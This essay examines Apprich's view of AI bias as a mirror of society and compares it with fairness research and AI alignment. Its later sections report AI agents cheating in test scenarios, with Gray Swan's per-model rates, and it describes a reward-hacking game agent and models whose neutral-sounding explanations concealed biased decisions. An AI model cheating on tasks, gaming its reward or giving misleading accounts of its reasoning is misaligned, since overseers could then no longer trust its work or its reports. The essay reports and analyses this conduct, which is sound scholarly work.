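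American society did not reverse its racial inequalities in three years, so the change must come from the software. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a model trained on an unequal society's text has to repeat that society's inequalities in every decision. It doesn't show that developers have made hiring fair, because, as Gao and colleagues say, a preference for Black names is also unequal treatment. They also had only one model from 2023, which is too few to generalize about models of that generation.

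Other researchers have found the older pattern. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace uses of language models, cites Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, who found that models favoured white-associated names in 85% of cases. They tested models that rank CVs by their similarity to a job description rather than answer "yes" or "no". *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description.

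Changing the setting can also bring back a bias that seemed to have gone. Earlier researchers had found that simply telling models not to discriminate removed most bias from hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, kept such instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Models could also become biased when a CV without a name mentioned a historically Black college. The models' written reasons for these decisions sounded neutral, so reading them would not have exposed the bias.

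Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the models' internal processing. As a model processes a CV, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over texts about Black people and texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to define a "race direction". During screening, they moved every applicant's activations to the midpoint between the two averages along that direction. If the white average were 3 and the Black average 1, for example, everyone would get 2. They did the same for gender. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. Two of the models lost less than 0.5% on a test of general knowledge, while others lost up to 3.7%.

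This resembles the repair that failed on word embeddings, since both remove differences along a direction. But Gonen and Goldberg tested whether gender groupings remained in the embeddings, while Karvonen and Marks tested whether the model's decisions changed. An edited model might still contain traces of race that have no effect in these tests but would elsewhere. The decisions matter more to an applicant who wants an interview, so the newer result is more encouraging. But an employer who rents a commercial model usually can't make such an edit, because the provider controls the activations.

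The paired hiring tests can also miss a great deal of inherited inequality, which matters to Apprich. Researchers keep the education and work history in each pair identical to isolate the effect of the name. But a real applicant whom employers have turned away for years because of her race has a shorter work history, and a model with a perfect score on the test would still rank her lower for it.

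### What Google and IBM teach

Apprich engages most closely with the practice of machine learning in an article about how beginners learn it. In *Learning Machine Learning*, Luchs, Apprich and Broersma (2023) worked through Google's Machine Learning Crash Course and IBM's introductory course on machine learning with the programming language Python, and analysed how the companies present the field. They argue that the courses help the companies recruit talent and make their own tools and models the standard. Google and IBM also promote an image of fair and democratic AI, which the article contrasts with the companies' dominance and their emphasis on efficiency and performance.

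Google's *A new course to teach people about fairness in machine learning* describes a 60-minute module that covers how human biases affect datasets and encourages developers to look for unfair effects on different groups. Google does not claim to have solved the problem, and says in its *Introduction to Fairness in Machine Learning* that understanding the limits of one's algorithm and data is "far from solved". Luchs and colleagues' criticism is therefore more convincing as a point about power than as a charge of false advertising. A developer may learn in an hour to check a model for bias, but the module doesn't give her a say in which models her employer builds.

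### Criticism from within the field

Many fairness researchers also reject purely technical repair. Selbst and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that computer scientists often define their problem too narrowly, considering only the data and the model. For example, a tool for bail decisions may satisfy a fairness measure, but what happens to defendants also depends on whether judges follow its advice. They also warn that the best solution may not involve technology. Chouldechova, who proved one of the field's central mathematical results, calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

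Some of these researchers also agree with Apprich that bias is partly unavoidable. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, argue that a system without any bias would be useless, so developers should ask which biases to reduce and which to keep. They distinguish error bias (inaccurate representations of the world), inequality bias (unequal treatment of groups) and process bias (departures from an ideal way of reasoning). The hospital algorithm, for example, could predict costs accurately and still treat equally sick patients unequally, so checking its cost predictions for errors could have missed the problem.

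These researchers differ from Apprich in how they judge particular systems. In an interview with Machine Learning for Science, the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg says that nobody can make an algorithm fair by pressing a button, and that more fairness usually means less accurate predictions. She would not let an algorithm decide whether someone goes to prison or whether a child stays with its parents, and she doubts that a judge short of time would often overrule an algorithm that only gave advice. But she expects systems that suggest diagnoses to doctors to do more good than harm.

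Apprich rarely makes such comparisons. He has said that machine code may reveal prejudices that institutions used to hide. This is close to von Luxburg's view that researchers can now measure the fairness of both algorithms and human decision-makers. She adds that humans will be fairer in some cases and algorithms in others.

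## What does he propose instead, and how does that differ from AI safety?

Apprich's alternatives to technical repair are mostly political and cultural, and he has developed some much further than others. He made the political proposals in his 2022 interview with Falkensteiner in the *AIL Talk Series*, where he said that big digital companies must "play by the rules of society", especially on taxation and the collective management of data, and need internal reorganisation.

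### Taxes, data trusts and unions

Apprich mentions taxation but doesn't say what governments should tax, what they should do with the money, or how this would reduce discrimination. He does explain why the companies worry him. Only global corporations can afford the computing power needed to turn huge amounts of data into valuable information, so commercial interests have displaced the public and artistic ones that helped shape the early internet.

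Apprich mentions data trusts only in a parenthesis. In a data trust, trustees manage data on behalf of the people it describes. Suppose the residents of two segregated neighbourhoods put their browsing records into one. The trustees could let a company use clicks on local news to recommend more news, but forbid it to use them to choose job adverts. That would block one route to discrimination without changing the algorithm. But to know which uses were harmful, the trustees would need the tests that fairness researchers have developed.

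His example of a union is the Amazon workers who organised on Staten Island in New York while Jeff Bezos was "busy exploring outer space". He doesn't explain how a warehouse union would change a recommendation system. *Secret Agents* suggests a connection by arguing that machine learning depends on labour that companies hide. People labelled by hand the more than 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image recognition. At its peak the project was one of the biggest employers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Facebook's assistant M relied for a long time on employees who pretended to be a chatbot. Apprich doesn't take the argument this far, but a union of labellers could bargain over their instructions as well as their pay, because workers who label pictures or comments help to decide what a system will count as a manager or an insult.

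### Art and hands-on criticism

He says more about art. He thinks most debates about AI are about better data or better models, and that artists can get beyond them by dealing with how digital culture is produced. One example he gives is Simon Denny's project *Mine*, which connects the mining of data with the mining of minerals. He is wary of the interview's topic, "decolonizing technology", because decolonisation means recovering stolen land. He prefers to speak of decentralising knowledge by studying the often violent origins of technology. He also recommends disability studies, whose scholars question what a culture treats as normal, and he warns critics against technophobia.

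These are reasons to look at technology differently, but they leave open what anyone should build. Bozzi made a similar complaint about the 2018 book in his *Theory, Culture & Society* review, *‘Pattern Discrimination’, by Apprich, Chun, Cramer & Steyerl*. He found the book convincing as a defence of theory, but thought the essays overlapped and would have liked chapters on cultural or artistic experiments. He mentions Fox Harrell's work, which Chun discusses in the book. Harrell's project tries to reduce the stigma that fixed categories can carry by developing avatars and personal profiles that respond to context.

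The programme in *Always Be Filtering* could serve as a reply to the review, though Apprich doesn't mention it. He complains that most research in cultural and media studies "dodges the technical aspect" of filtering and deals only with its effects. He wants scholars to work with the techniques themselves, for instance through TensorFlow, Google's free software for building neural networks, or through the companies' online courses. He expects this to correct the mistaken beliefs that algorithms are objective because they are indifferent to human decisions, and that they are black boxes nobody can understand.

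This is his most developed proposal, and he, Luchs and Broersma followed it in their study of Google's and IBM's courses. It only partly answers Bozzi, who wanted to see people making something different, because the courses teach beginners to make the usual thing. Apprich explains collaborative filtering well enough for a reader to see where someone could intervene, but he doesn't design another filter. He concludes that society has to move from "know-how" to "know-why", meaning a shared understanding of what digital technologies are for.

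### Technology as a reflection of people

Apprich bases these proposals on the idea that technologies are "reflections of ourselves". He told Falkensteiner that people can engage with machines properly once they see them this way, and he called technologies crystallisations of social relations.

*Secret Agents* explains the idea with psychoanalysis. On Apprich's reading, Sigmund Freud held that a mind develops through its dealings with the outside world, so nobody can understand it by studying the brain alone. The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan gave language the central role, arguing that people never fully control what they say because they did not choose what their words mean. Apprich thinks something similar happens when a neural network learns from human language and picks up associations that no engineer decided to teach it. He includes these associations in what he calls the "technological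 unconscious". He therefore borrows a question from the analysis of paranoia, "Who speaks?" If a hiring model ranks women lower, the answer might include the managers who made the old decisions and the company that chose what the model should predict.

Two early chatbots, which Apprich (2019) compares in "Die Maschine auf der Couch" (The Machine on the Couch), show where the idea works and where it doesn't. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. It imitated a therapist by turning the patient's statements into questions, so it needed no knowledge of the patient or the world. A few years later, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote PARRY, which simulated a paranoid 28-year-old man who believed that a betting mafia was after him. The program searched each conversation for signs of malice and treated harmless remarks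 as threats.

ELIZA was a kind of mirror, since nearly everything of substance came from the user. PARRY's hostility came from rules that Colby's team had written, and a friendlier visitor would not have removed them. Large language models partly resemble both programs, because they learn from what people have written and their developers then train them further to behave in certain ways.

Apprich also distrusts the picture of an independent machine because he sees "self-generating" AI as a fetish in Karl Marx's sense, a product that people credit with powers that come from the labour behind it. He argues that the fantasy hides the labellers, the users who supply data and the companies that profit. But he doesn't rule out machine autonomy. Earlier in *Secret Agents*, he writes that if a child can progress from dependency to increasing autonomy, "there is no good reason why a machine shouldn't".

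### Error as a source of knowledge

The other idea is that people can learn from machines when they go wrong. According to its publisher, *Errant Intelligence* treats deviations, inconsistencies and "errant behaviour" as fundamental to discovering new knowledge, and rejects the view that progress is a matter of optimisation. In his conclusion, Apprich connects this idea with the incompleteness of formal systems. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Apprich argues that computers inherit such paradoxes, and that people must acknowledge the strange side of computation to learn anything new from it.

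Gödel's theorem doesn't help to explain social bias, because its limits apply equally to a fair hiring program and an unfair one. An episode in *Always Be Filtering* is a better illustration. In 1884 Charles Chamberland, an assistant of Louis Pasteur, invented a porcelain filter that removed bacteria from water. Researchers later found that something infectious could pass through its pores and multiply, and so discovered viruses. They could learn from the filter's failure because they could tell that the filtered liquid was still infectious. Likewise, researchers can learn from a machine learning error only if they can detect it. Even when they can, the error can still harm someone, such as a reliable applicant who is denied a loan because of a bank's model.

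Apprich (2024), writing in *KI und Frieden* ("AI and Peace"), is concerned with systems that repeat the past too faithfully. According to the summary in Eurozine's *Alternative AI* (2024), he argues that neural networks make the past "an implicit rule for the future" and so perpetuate stereotypes, whereas Bayesian networks, which reason with probabilities, infer their predictions "intuitively" and can break existing patterns.

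Bayesian methods can depart from the record because they combine it with a prior assumption. Suppose a company has promoted 2 of the 10 women it hired. A model that copies the record gives the next woman a 20% chance. A Bayesian model might start with a prior worth ten more cases, five of them promotions, and its estimate would be 7 out of 20, or 35%. But if the record contained 200 promotions among 1,000 women, the same prior would give 205 out of 1,010, or 20.3%. A mild assumption of equality has little effect against a long history of discrimination. Someone has to decide that the history is a bad guide and choose a stronger assumption, and the creativity Apprich hopes for is more in that decision than in the mathematics.

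### Bias as an alignment problem

In the 2022 interview, *Secret Agents* and *Always Be Filtering*, Apprich doesn't discuss AI alignment or existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. His differences with AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, therefore have to be inferred from what he says about machine learning in general. The "peace" in *KI und Frieden* is between rival schools of AI research. The University of Applied Arts Vienna also lists a 2022 article called "Fetisch KI", whose title recalls his argument about fetishism.

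AI safety researchers can explain bias without any theory of society. Developers can seldom state exactly what they want, so they train a system on a substitute, such as past decisions, a score or human ratings. The system learns whatever does well on the substitute. If that differs from what the developers wanted, the system is misaligned, and social bias is one form of misalignment.

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a history of this research, discusses the two kinds of failure together, opening with gender stereotypes in word embeddings, the dispute over COMPAS, and a boat in a video game. OpenAI's researchers had trained a program to play a racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming that a high score meant racing well. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it outscored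 human players. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness failed in the same way, and researchers greatly improved it by changing what it predicted.

The advantage of this account is that engineers can act on it. They can compare the behaviour they wanted with the behaviour they got, change the training, and test again on new cases. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes one such effort. In training, the company rewards its models for answers that fit a set of traits, including fairness to opposing political views. It then tests them with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair making the same request from opposing political sides. Claude Opus 4.1 treated the two sides evenly in 95% of pairs and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%, as judged by another Anthropic model. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (May 2025) and OpenAI's for GPT-5 (August 2025)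 both report a test for prejudice against social groups, which uses questions about people in short scenarios, some of which lack the information needed to answer. GPT-4 had done well on questions of this kind while still showing biased associations in indirect tests, so a good result is only partial evidence that the training worked.

### Is there a correct target?

Apprich doubts that there is a right answer for the system to miss, although talk of misalignment suggests there is one. He argues that society must renegotiate the "ground truth" of filtering "again and again". In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. Apprich's point is that someone chose those answers and others may object.

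Many alignment researchers would agree. In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several things a system could be aligned with, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can conflict, as when a gambler prefers a chatbot that helps him bet, even though betting is against his interests. Gabriel thinks developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the one true morality. He considers human rights, choice behind a "veil of ignorance" and democratic procedures as ways to find them. Developers' documents also leave room for conflict. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026), which describes the character the company hopes to give its models, lists equal and fair treatment among many values that a model has to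 weigh.

So the disagreement is more about who sets the target than about whether a single target exists. A company wrote that constitution, and Apprich would ask why a company should. Alignment in the narrow sense can even make matters worse, because a system aligned with a prejudiced employer would carry out that employer's prejudiced wishes. Unions and data trusts would give other people some power over the choice, which a list of values cannot do. But Apprich doesn't say what should happen if a fair negotiation ends with a majority in favour of discrimination, whereas Gabriel's appeal to human rights at least offers the minority an argument.

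Sometimes the right choice is to have no system, and Weizenbaum raised an objection of this kind that neither approach fully answers. Apprich reports in the 2019 essay that Colby wanted to offer computer therapy to hundreds of patients, and that Weizenbaum rejected the idea as immoral whether or not it could be made to work.

### Do failures mirror society or arise in training?

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It measured how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) cheated across 25 scenarios. The financial news site East Money also reported on the cheating rates that month.

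| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All these developers draw heavily on the same public internet. If cheating only mirrored the society that wrote the internet's text, the models' cheating rates should be much closer together. Google's two models differ by nearly 55 percentage points, so a model's cheating rate doesn't depend only on which company built it. Choices in training probably explain part of the gap, as the alignment account predicts.

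The figures don't identify those choices, because the models differ in size, data and ability as well as in the behaviour their developers rewarded, and a developer could also have trained against similar tests. Isolating the cause would require training the same model in two ways and comparing the results. Cheating is also a different failure from racism. A program rewarded for passing tests may discover cheating by trial and error, as the boat discovered the lagoon, but it could hardly come up with the stereotype that women should run wedding workshops without human examples. The mirror therefore explains social bias better than it explains cheating, though developers can still influence how much of the bias reaches a decision.

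Apprich could reply that training choices are social too. Companies under pressure to release products quickly may reward results and neglect how a model gets them. That is plausible, but it broadens the idea that models reflect society. If rates of 0.8% and 62.8% both reflect society, the idea can no longer be used to predict anything about a particular model. It becomes informative again when someone identifies which part of society is responsible, such as a firm's deadlines or past hiring decisions, and checks whether changing that part changes the model.

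### Does danger grow with capability?

Many AI safety researchers expect misaligned systems to become more dangerous as they become more capable. A better planner finds more ways to score well without doing what its developers meant, including some that people may not notice. The boat's trick was harmless because the system could only steer a boat in a game. A system with the same flaw and access to a company's accounts could do real damage.

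For Apprich, the harm depends mainly on who owns a system and where people use it. *Secret Agents* warns that the decisions of private owners and shareholders will have huge effects as machine learning spreads to news, medicine and care for the elderly. This argument applies even if the machines aren't clever. A clerk could have applied the hotel chain's rule about guests under 22 by hand, and a lender could do much more harm with an equally simple rule.

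Gray Swan's results don't fully fit either view. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available to the public and cheated least, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more often. But people give capable systems more work and more access. At a rate of 0.8%, a model that carried out a million similar tasks would cheat in about 8,000 of them, and the harm would depend on what those tasks were.

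Apprich's argument about fetishism is a useful warning against blaming "the AI" for a company's decisions, but a poor reason to dismiss the danger of AI. Hidden workers and profit-seeking owners can produce a system that acts in ways none of them intended. Apprich himself said in 2018 that machines might become increasingly autonomous, in which case it would matter whether anyone can control them, as well as who does.
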